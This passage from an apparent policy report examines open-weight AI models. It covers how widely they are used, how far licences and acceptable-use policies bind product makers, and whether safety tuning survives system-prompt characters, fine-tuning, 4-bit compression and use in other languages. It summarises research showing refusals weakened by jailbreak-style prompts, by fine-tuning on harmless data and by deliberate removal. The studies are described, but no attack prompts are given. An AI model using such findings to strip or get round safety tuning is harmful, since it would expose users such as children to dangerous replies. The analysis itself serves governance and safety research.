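Counting the people a model reaches would require listing every product built on it, finding out how many users each has, and counting people who use more than one product only once. Neither Lambert and Brand nor Longpre and colleagues attempt this for any model family.

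The main obstacle to measuring this spread is compiling a list of products that use open-weight models, because companies need not disclose which model they use. Outsiders had to discover what Cursor's model was built on, and FoloToy named a model that OpenAI said FoloToy could not have been using. A product may also switch models from one month to the next, or send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another.

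Meta knows how many people use Meta AI, but that number doesn't measure how widely Llama is used. Until 2026, Meta AI users were using Meta's own copy of Llama, and the count didn't include people talking to a companion app that runs on downloaded Llama. When Meta moved the Meta AI app and website to Muse Spark, the people using them stopped using Llama but still counted as Meta AI users, while companies running downloaded Llama could carry on as before.

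### Who is in a position to observe use

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examine what companies can learn about an AI system once people are using it. They wrote the report for NIST, the US government's standards institute, after three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and a review of 87 papers. The report explains why reach is hard to estimate, but it gives no estimate because it covers the monitoring of particular systems and explicitly excludes the measurement of adoption.

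Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring. More generally, they cite research finding that a developer does not know how its model is used unless a company deploying it monitors use and shares what it learns. The company may have good reasons not to share this information. Its logs can contain personal data that it cannot legally disclose without consent, it may have promised its business customers privacy, and it may consider the information a trade secret.

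Even a company with full logs may not know who its users are. One workshop participant thought it important to find out whether they were children, doctors or elderly people in care, since this changes how much harm a bad answer can do. Another complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These are opinions, but they fit the case of Kumma, where OpenAI acted only after PIRG published its findings.

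### Whether wide reach gives the developer influence

Lambert and Brand treat adoption as a measure of the "balance of influence" between countries that build open models, and Longpre and colleagues write of market power. But a developer cannot see or change a downloaded copy, so it isn't obvious how a large number of copies gives it influence over anything. The argument that it does needs roughly these premises:

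1. Product makers mostly keep the behaviour that the model came with.
2. They return to the same developer for later versions.
3. The faults of one base model recur in many products, which shows how far the developer's choices carry.

If all this is right, the developer of a popular model shapes a great many products without controlling any of them.

The premise about defaults is plausible for products that run a model unchanged, since the product's maker would have to act to change the model's behaviour. It is less plausible for fine-tuned models, because many of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives were made to behave differently from Qwen. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used examples weakened a model's safety tuning, so a maker can lose a default without meaning to.

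Product makers may also keep a model's defaults because they don't know what those defaults are. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the description that developers publish with the weights, but only 376 had any fields specifically about safety. Developers rarely disclosed in the cards whether a model had learned from another model's outputs, so a product maker often can't tell where its model's way of refusing requests came from. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information the cards contained about such matters.

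There is less support for the claim that product makers come back for later versions. In January 2025, Llama had 37.4% of the tokens in OpenRouter's figures. Seven months later, it had no model in the top ten, although Meta had released Llama 4 in between. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. A product maker that reaches models through a host can often switch by changing the model name in its requests and retesting the product.

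Still, OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily makers switch, because the company sells easy access to many models. Llama's share fell more slowly among people who make derivatives, and its 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 is respectable for a family with few recent releases. Qwen kept at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, through several new versions. Returning makers could explain this, but so could newcomers choosing Qwen for the first time. None of the studies follows individual companies from one version to the next.

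A company that has fine-tuned a model must repeat the training if it switches to another developer's model or installs the same developer's next version. The companies least likely to leave a developer may therefore also be the least likely to update, and the developer can influence them only through the version they already have.

For shared faults there is a good argument but little direct measurement. Use is certainly concentrated enough for the spread of flaws that Tse and colleagues warn of to be a concern. Longpre and colleagues took every model that had been among the 200 most downloaded in any week between June 2020 and August 2025. There were 2,875 of them, out of 1.88 million on the site, and they had 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's March report gives the same percentage for just 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this result.)

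Derivatives are even more concentrated. If Qwen accounts for 69% of new ones, the chance that two picked at random both come from Qwen is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48%. Those two may still have different faults, because the Qwen3 series alone contains 66 models, a fault in one may be absent from another, and fine-tuning can remove or add faults. A recurring fault would not give the developer influence it could use, since it did not choose the fault and cannot make anyone install a correction.

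To measure how often faults recur, researchers would have to test many products for the same fault and know which model each product runs on. PIRG's work on toys showed that the testing is feasible, but product makers would have to tell the researchers which models they use.

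## Control over use: licences and acceptable-use policies

A developer that releases weights can still attach written terms to the download. The terms might forbid certain uses, require large companies to give credit or sign a separate agreement, or permit nearly everything. They control use only as far as product makers choose to follow them or courts would enforce them, and it is hard to be confident of either with open-weight models.

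### Model cards, use policies and licences

A model card only describes a model. If a developer warns in the card that nobody has tested the model with children, a toy company should take the warning seriously, but it does not break a promise to the developer by ignoring it.

An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden or restricted uses. It binds a product maker that agrees to it or accepts a licence that includes it. Without such agreement, a policy posted on the developer's website does little more than state the developer's wishes.

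A licence gives permission to copy, change and redistribute the weights, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission. These conditions can bind anyone who takes the weights, including product makers, hosting providers and people who fine-tune the model and pass it on. They don't normally bind a child talking to a toy bear, because the child hasn't copied the weights or agreed to the licence. The toy company can write its own terms for its customers, but then it has to enforce them.

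Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for all three documents. They found an explicit licence for 425 models (85.0%) but an acceptable-use policy for only 106 (21.2%). Permissive licences covered 307 models (61.4%), including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Seventy-five models had no stated licence, so if copyright covers their weights, nobody has clear permission to copy them.

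The share of models with a usage policy depends heavily on whether Qwen's is counted. Alibaba publishes one on its website, but neither the licences nor the model cards mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and counting their policy would have raised the share to about 40%. Excluding it seems right if the aim is to measure who is bound by a policy, since a product maker could read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning that the policy existed.

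### What the main licences require

Five sets of terms cover most of the range.

| Terms | Limits by company size | Limits on conduct | Credit and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a licence | Acceptable Use Policy, part of the licence | A notice with every copy, and a naming rule for derivatives |
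| Gemma Terms of Use (Gemma 2 and 3) | None | Prohibited Use Policy, part of the terms | A copy of the terms for everyone who receives the model or a derivative |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | None | None | A copyright notice, plus the model's name on screen in very large products |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | None | A list of restricted uses, part of the licence | Existing notices, and the same restrictions for later recipients |
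| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | None | None | Existing notices and a copy of the licence |

Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users dates from Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a way to lock out rivals. It affects very few companies, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* bases it only on user numbers in the month before the version's release. A company that passes the threshold later can therefore keep using Llama 4 without asking Meta for permission. The naming rule affects many more people, because anyone who trains a model on Llama or its outputs and then distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

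The licence incorporates a separate document that sets the rules on conduct. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids, among other things, presenting Llama's outputs as human-generated and failing to tell users about known dangers of the product. A companion chatbot that claimed to be a real woman in Manchester would break the first of these rules. If FoloToy's bear had run on Llama 4, the company would have had to disclose the bear's known faults after PIRG published them. The policy also does not grant companies based in the European Union the licence's rights to multimodal Llama 4 models. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a toy company in Lyon would have no permission to build on either.

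Developers change these licences and policies, though sometimes trivially. Meta amended the Llama 3 licence on 13 August 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that it updated only the web addresses of the documentation, the download page and the use policy.

Google's terms depend on the version of Gemma. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Gemma 2's code is under Apache 2.0 but its weights are not. The weights come with the Gemma Terms of Use, which restrict sexually explicit content, among other things. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0 and dropped the use policy, according to PenguPress. The older terms still apply to product makers that run Gemma 2.

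Moonshot licenses Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence plus one condition, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface. The condition also covers products built on derivatives. The licence does not restrict what a product does to its users. People disagree about how to classify such a licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* lists the almost identical Kimi K2 version as "Permissive", while Chae and colleagues count modified MIT licences as partially restrictive. Maffulli (2025) raised the question on an open-source licensing mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, where "badgeware" means software whose licence requires a visible credit.

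Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people use and modify a model but forbid uses that the developer considers harmful, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). The RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion has one of the longest lists of restrictions among the developers' rules that Chae and colleagues compare. It covers deception, discrimination, exploitation, personal data, automated decisions, and medical and legal uses. People who pass the model on must impose the same restrictions on whoever receives it.

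Apache 2.0 gives the original developer almost no control over use. It grants broad rights to use, change, sell and redistribute the model, which are irrevocable as long as the user meets a few conditions. These mostly concern keeping notices, and a user who sues over patents loses the patent licence. If FoloToy put Muse Glimmer in its bear and the bear told children where to find matches, Meta could complain publicly, but FoloToy would not have broken the licence.

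Some developers add a use policy to a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that this doesn't work, because Apache 2.0 already grants the rights that the policy is meant to restrict, doesn't require anyone to accept further terms, and sets out all its conditions for redistribution. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also rules out restrictions on fields of use. Qwen is the most important case, because it has by far the most published derivatives of any model family and most of its models are under Apache 2.0. Its use rules therefore probably bind hardly anyone who downloads its models.

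### Why developers are giving up use restrictions

Other developers have also dropped use restrictions, some before Google. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). Stable Diffusion moved from use restrictions to an open-source licence, then back to restrictions. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Glimmer after years of custom Llama licences.

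The Japanese project LLM-jp explains why it chose Apache 2.0 in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). With custom terms, honest users have to spend time and pay legal fees to work out whether each planned use is allowed, while people who intend to misuse the model may ignore the terms. Restrictions could therefore discourage useful research without preventing much harm. LLM-jp concludes that a licence is a poor way to stop harmful uses, not that those uses are acceptable.

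Licence restrictions may do little to stop anonymous wrongdoers, but a company with a brand and a legal department has reasons to obey them even when nobody is watching. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises businesses to check an open-weight model's licence, including its limits on use and its rules on attribution, before they deploy the model. Companies that follow this advice may drop a plan or a model without the developer knowing. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the lack of court cases does not show that restrictions have no effect.

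Competition probably matters too. In April 2025 Willison thought the Llama licence was becoming a liability for Meta because product makers had good alternatives. A developer that wants its model in as many products as possible has little to gain from rules it can't enforce and its rivals don't impose.

Some companies have made their revenue conditions stricter. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a programming model released in December 2025, gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than the one for K2.5. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" and argues that nearly every cloud company selling access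 to models exceeds it.

The K3 rule could give Moonshot some control over use, though its purpose is evidently commercial. In a separate agreement, Moonshot could require hosts to keep logs or to cut off customers who endanger children. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day its weights were released, but the terms they agreed with Moonshot are not public. The rule probably would not cover a toy company that ran K3 on its own rented server, because the licence exempts end-user products in which the model only powers specific features.

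### The argument that a licence controls use

Suppose that a developer forbids the use of its model in toys for small children, and a company puts the model into a talking bear anyway. For the licence to give the developer control, four things have to be true:

1. The developer holds an enforceable right in the weights.
2. The terms bind the toy company.
3. The developer can find out about the breach.
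4. The developer has a remedy that works.

There is a serious objection to each, and the doubts about ownership make those about agreement worse.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A copyright licence permits copying that would otherwise be illegal. If copyright doesn't protect a model's weights, copying them isn't infringement, and the developer can't use copyright law against someone who ignores the licence's conditions.

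Copyright generally requires a human author, but a model's weights are set by a training program. Chae and colleagues therefore think that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, though they acknowledge that there is no settled precedent. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation is firmer, describing a file of weights as "basically data" in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data and designed the training. Courts would have to decide whether those choices make the weights a work of authorship, and their answers may differ between countries.

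If copyright does protect the weights, the developer is in a strong legal position. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court allowed a programmer to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright. Chae and colleagues cite the case to show that such licences don't depend on the user's agreement. A toy company that copied protected weights in breach of a condition could not defend itself by claiming that it had never agreed to the licence.

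Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, and a contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose someone accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and posts the files on a file-sharing network, where a toy company gets them. Meta might have a claim against the person who posted the files, but it would struggle to bring one against the toy company, with which it has no contract.

Even with a valid copyright, it may be unclear what the licence covers. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a set of Kurdish speech models whose licence forbids distributing modified versions. The project's code stores the models' weights at half their original precision, as many product makers do to save memory. It's unclear whether the result is a modified version, because Creative Commons wrote the licence for creative works and no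 court has decided what counts as a derivative of model weights. The same doubt could affect any product maker that compresses a model to fit on a phone.

Lawyers have tried to write terms that suit models better. The Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of its OpenMDW licence in May 2026. Chae and colleagues propose a revision of Apache 2.0 that would refer to models and outputs instead of software, cover legal rights besides copyright, and make a use policy part of the licence. The revision would remove the conflict between licence and policy, but it could not create a copyright where the law recognises none.

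### Whether the product maker has agreed

Many developers try to obtain agreement to their terms through use of the model alone, so a company could be treated as having agreed to a document that none of its staff has opened. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy. NVIDIA (2026) similarly treats using, copying or changing any part of a model as acceptance of its Open Model Agreement.

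US courts have been sceptical of such terms on websites. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which Chae and colleagues cite, an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms available only through a link, because he had no adequate notice of them. A use policy linked from a licence in a download folder may meet the same objection. A policy like Qwen's, which neither the licence nor the model card mentions, seems even less likely to bind someone who has never visited the policy's page.

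Companies can plead ignorance of the licence less easily than ordinary customers can. A company that has built a business on Llama, and whose lawyers have reviewed the licence, can hardly claim not to know its terms. The developer can also require people to identify themselves and accept the terms before they download the model, which gives it a record of who agreed and when. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises developers who care about compliance to use contracts or restricted downloads rather than rely on a licence label. However, the record omits anyone who gets a copy of the model elsewhere.

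Hosting providers can also pass a developer's terms on to customers. Databricks, which hosts models for business customers, lists each model's licence and use policy in its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* and makes customers responsible for complying with them. This helps the developer, because customers can't easily claim they weren't told about the terms. But the list doesn't commit Databricks to checking what its customers build.

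### Whether restrictions survive in derivatives

A product maker is least likely to know about a restriction when several people have already modified and redistributed the model. Suppose a developer releases a model with a use policy, a hobbyist fine-tunes it to play characters, another merges the result with a second model, and a third compresses the merged model for home computers. If one of these people leaves out the original terms, the maker of a companion app that uses the compressed version may never see those terms.

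Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They then used a program to search each model's licence text for restrictions on harmful uses, substituting the standard text if the record gave only the licence's name. On 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had classified, the program was right in 96% of the cases where it reported restrictions, and it found 91% of the restrictions present.

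They started from 1,916 original models with use restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps, where each fine-tuning, merger or compression counts as one step. The share of descendants that still showed any use restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share remaining after h steps is roughly

R(h) = 2^(−h / 1.31)

which gives about 35% after two steps and 20% after three. The companion app in the example uses a model three steps from the original, so its maker would have about a one in five chance of finding a restriction in the model's public record.

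Xu and colleagues also asked the broader question of whether the public record allows any conclusion about which terms apply. They counted a clear permissive licence as a usable record, but not a missing or contradictory one. After one step, only 38% of models had a usable record. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% there, although most models already lacked a usable record after one step.

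Merged models seem slightly more likely to end up with a permissive licence when their parents had conflicting terms. The share was 6.6%, against 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is small and that the age of the models may explain part of it.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software than in models. In a comparison with PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, licences also became less strict over the first two steps, but then levelled off. A plausible explanation is that a Python package normally lists the packages it needs, so anyone can follow the chain and read each licence, while a fine-tuned model contains altered copies of the original numbers and no such list. The comparison is loose because it scores how strict software licences are, not whether they restrict harmful uses.

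Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that Hugging Face might impose. Making models inherit their parents' terms had no effect until the site enforced the rule on more than half of the models with missing licences, because many of those models have no known ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon from seven steps to about twenty at 75% enforcement. Part of that gain arises because the simulation labels a model as restricted when nobody knows where its terms came from, which completes the record but may be wrong.

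Xu and colleagues measured what people can find in public records, but the original restrictions may still be legally binding after everyone has stopped mentioning them. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, are labelled MIT, but according to Chae and colleagues, the terms of the Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek started from also apply. A product maker who reads only the label might use a Llama derivative for years without knowing about Meta's policy. Meta would then find it harder to prove that the maker had agreed to its terms.

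Restrictions are lost even more often when models are built into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects using models with special AI licences kept those licences' terms, compared with 91.9% for permissive licences. *Don't Trust the Label* found 4.2% for AI licences. These numbers probably overstate how often people break the rules. A programmer can put an MIT licence on her app's code and still obey the Llama licence for the model it uses, because the code and the weights are separate works. But someone who reuses her app and reads only its licence would not learn that Meta's policy applies.

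### Finding a breach and doing something about it

Without logs, the rules that matter most to a product's users are usually the hardest for a developer to check. Anyone who opens the product can see that a credit is missing, provided they know which model it uses. But a rule against deceiving users concerns private conversations, so the developer may learn of a breach only if a user complains or a group like PIRG runs a test.

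A developer that learns of a breach can end the licence, the penalty Chae and colleagues list for Llama 4. For Gemma and DeepSeek, they list restrictions on usage. Neither penalty stops the toy company's copy from working, so a developer that cannot persuade the company or its host has to sue. A lawsuit may be worthwhile against a large company in the same country, especially one that hopes to sell shares or sign further deals, but suing an anonymous seller abroad would probably not be worth the expense.

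Chae and colleagues accept most of this and suggest relying less on courts. They propose that repositories ask people to acknowledge the rules before downloading, let users report violations, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Such measures could influence a product maker that cares about its reputation or needs the repository, but would have little effect on other companies.

There is little evidence of how a court would decide. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed* described use restrictions as untested in court. The decisions that Chae and colleagues cited a year later concern software and websites, not licences for model weights. Developers may still have enforced their terms without a publicly known case, since terminating a licence takes only a letter and both companies may prefer to keep it quiet.

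### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, launched its Composer 2 model as its own work, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. The company appeared to have ignored a licence condition.

VentureBeat reports that a developer named Fynn found out within hours. He routed the editor's internet traffic through a program on his own computer and read the requests it sent. One contained the model's identifier, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. His post about it drew 2.6 million views.

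Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day. He added that only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was a mistake not to have named the base model from the start, and Cursor promised to do so next time.

The licence would require Cursor's editor to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently if Composer 2 counted as a derivative of Kimi K2.5, the product earned more than $20 million a month, and no other agreement applied. Given its valuation, Cursor very probably earned that much. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have been meeting the requirement.

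But Moonshot did not complain. It said it was proud that Kimi was the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting provider. The partnership contract is not public. It may have replaced the public licence with other terms or left the display condition in place, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke any rule.

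Moonshot's later licence for K3 exempts companies of any size from the display condition if they use the model through "certified inference partners". The K2.5 licence had no such exemption. Moonshot may have been writing down what it had already agreed with companies such as Fireworks, or it may have changed its policy after the episode. It gives up the credit but gains a business relationship with the host, which may be worth more to it.

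The case is weak evidence that developers can detect how others use their models. Fynn identified the base model because Cursor had left its name in a request that people could read. Cursor had blocked such inspection in the previous version, Composer 1.5, and soon did the same in Composer 2. If the request had used a different identifier, someone would have had to recognise Kimi from its behaviour. It is also unclear whether Moonshot learned anything from the discovery, since Fireworks may already have told it who the customer was.

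The breach was also unusually easy to spot. Once people knew the base model, they could check for the credit by looking at the screen. If Moonshot had instead forbidden Cursor to use Kimi for some harmful purpose, no one could have told from the identifier whether Cursor was doing so.

Publicity put pressure on Cursor, and it worked quickly. Cursor presents itself as a serious AI laboratory, and it had a reputation to lose among its customers, programmers who read the same websites as Fynn. A little-known maker of companion apps might have ignored the publicity.

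Because Moonshot treated the use as authorised, no court had to decide whether it owns a right in Kimi's weights, whether the display condition bound Cursor, or how far a company can retrain a model before the result stops being a derivative. On the last question, Cursor could have argued that three-quarters of the computing was its own. Moonshot could have answered that Cursor started from Kimi's weights to save the cost of training a model from scratch.

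## Control over behaviour: whether safety tuning survives in a product

Unlike a licence, which works only if the product maker obeys it, safety tuning is built into the model's weights. If FoloToy had built its bear on gpt-oss-120b without reading the licence, the bear would still have started with the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, though FoloToy's later changes could have removed them.

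### How a model learns to refuse

After its main training, a language model only continues text. If asked how to make poison, it may well answer, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. Developers usually change this behaviour in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, with refusals as the example replies to dangerous requests. Training adjusts the weights θ to make

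−log p(reply | request, θ)

smaller, which is the same as making the example reply more probable.

The second stage is preference training. The model writes two replies to the same request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes replies like it more likely. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two typical methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict which reply people would pick, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimisation trains directly on the pairs of replies, without a separate model.

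Safety tuning makes openings such as "I can't help with that" very likely after certain requests, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. It does not put a list of forbidden subjects into the model. Research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* suggests that safety tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a small share of the weights. A change that barely affects a model's general ability could therefore disturb its refusals.

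A product maker that fine-tunes the model uses the first stage again, with its own examples. It looks for the change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log p(replyᵢ | requestᵢ, θ + Δ)

The training loss is summed over only the product maker's examples. If none of them is a refusal, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping or losing its refusals, so any change in them is a side effect.

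### Defaults and constraints

GPT-4o's safety tuning was close to a constraint on FoloToy, meaning behaviour that holds even if a product's maker wants to remove it. FoloToy could write a system prompt but could change the weights only through a service that OpenAI ran. The same tuning in downloaded weights is mainly a default. The product inherits it unless someone changes it, and the maker can retrain the weights without asking anyone.

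Tse and colleagues observe that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether it survives further training. Deliberately removing it takes few resources with present methods. It takes some skill, which many makers lack, but they can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

Users of a finished app can't access the weights, so the same refusals are harder for them to bypass, though far from secure. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B on 400 prompts built on tricks people use to get round refusals. The model complied with 45.0% of them, though some of the requests were mild.

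Still, a model's default training can do a lot for a product maker who doesn't change it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The assistant version scored 17.5 points higher on tests of harmful requests and 34.5 points higher on tests of help with cyberattacks. The assistant training covered more than safety, so safety tuning may not account for the whole improvement. But a small company with no safety staff gets all of that improvement by downloading the assistant version.

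### Adding a character with a system prompt

Giving the model a character through a system prompt is the lightest change a product maker can make, but even this can affect whether the model refuses a request.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the office manager Michael Scott. Six of the models were open-weight, from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families. The conversations with each character ran for more than 100 rounds, with test questions inserted at ten points. Some questions were harmful, and others only sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python program.

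At the start of a conversation, models playing a character answered more of the harmful questions than the same models did without one, and also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their characters less and refused harmful questions about as often as they did without one. The difference between models with and without a character was smaller in larger models.

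This looks like the opposite of what happened with Kumma, which behaved worse in long conversations. However, PIRG's testers kept returning to sex and drugs, while these researchers asked a standard question after a long chat about something else. The testers' persistence may have affected Kumma more than the length of the conversations did.

A system prompt can also strengthen refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Earlier studies cited in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that pleasant characters gave only limited protection, while nasty ones made toxic replies much more common. The results may differ because refusing is part of a safety monitor's job but may not be part of a pleasant character's. If a toy company writes "you are a kind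 bear" in its system prompt, that line will probably protect users less than an explicit safety instruction would.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals goes back to 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, going through each collection once. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

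| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, so keeping the weights did not prevent the damage.

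Makers can limit the loss of safety tuning by adding refusals to their training examples. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 safety examples the rate was 22.1%, so adding more did not return the model to its original level of safety.

Later measurements are less alarming but more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. They tested each model on 1,840 unsafe prompts after every pass through the training examples. Harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the fifth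 pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as when they started, and the smaller Qwen model was safer. Only the smaller Llama was more harmful on average.

Qi and colleagues stopped after one pass in their main tests, roughly where the later study found the most harm. The studies also used different models and judges. Qi and colleagues retrained all of Llama's weights, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. It would be rash to conclude that newer models have solved the problem.

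Part of the variation in safety after fine-tuning is due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated every training run five times with different random seeds, and found that fine-tuning made models less safe and safety test results less consistent. A maker that trains and tests its model only once therefore has a rather uncertain measurement of its product's safety.

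The researchers in these experiments chose the training data, whereas Han and Takahashi tested fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face. Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's assistant version, but one of them was Meta's own model from before the assistant training. Among the other seven, the average loss was 3.1 points and the median was 2.0, with results ranging from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. Four models in the Qwen3-1.7B family showed no average loss of safety but refused more harmless requests.

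The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately included some models whose makers had tried to weaken refusals. The range of results still matters more to a product maker than the average, because someone who picks a fine-tuned model from a repository can't tell from the original model whether the fine-tuned one will be slightly safer or much less safe.

Products that listen and speak may have the same problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens the safety tuning of models that take in sound directly.

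### Compressing a model for a phone

A model on a phone is often a 4-bit copy, in which each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values. Makers usually check that the copy is still capable, but Kaya notes that they tend not to check whether it still refuses the requests the original model refused.

Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the 400 prompts described above, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower figure is not clearly an improvement. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B did no differently from the original on the 400 prompts, but in a separate stress test that made refusing harder, it gave harmful replies 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

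To find out why, Kaya added errors the same size as the rounding errors but in a shuffled pattern. On average, these had almost no effect. Reversing the real errors reversed the direction of the change in behaviour. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The popular Q4_K_M format did not shift the behaviour of either Llama or Qwen2.5. In another audit that Kaya cites, some compressed copies changed their refusals by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M copy changed by more than 3.

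Compressing the models to 8 bits, as a hosting provider might do to save memory, had no measurable effect on the overall rates. But in the stress test, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. A maker that tries only a dozen questions before and after compression could easily see a meaningless change or miss an important one.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites earlier research reporting that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusals. The original developer can't test for this in advance, because other people make many of the compressed copies after release.

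### Other languages

A toy bear sold in France needs to refuse harmful requests in French. There is much less evidence about refusals in French than in English, and most of the experiments above used English prompts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety tuning in several languages. It found that the side effects of tuning, measured as refusals of harmless requests and worse answers, differed from those in English. Part of the loss in helpfulness came from poorer answers, which a maker that counts only refusals would miss.

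Those results concern harmless requests, so they don't show how often a model gives dangerous answers in French that it would refuse in English. Han and Takahashi cite work in which safety failed in several languages after fine-tuning on a narrow task. This suggests that after each change to the weights, a maker should test every language it sells in. A small toy company with ten markets, each with its own language, would need ten rounds of tests per update.

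### What guard models add

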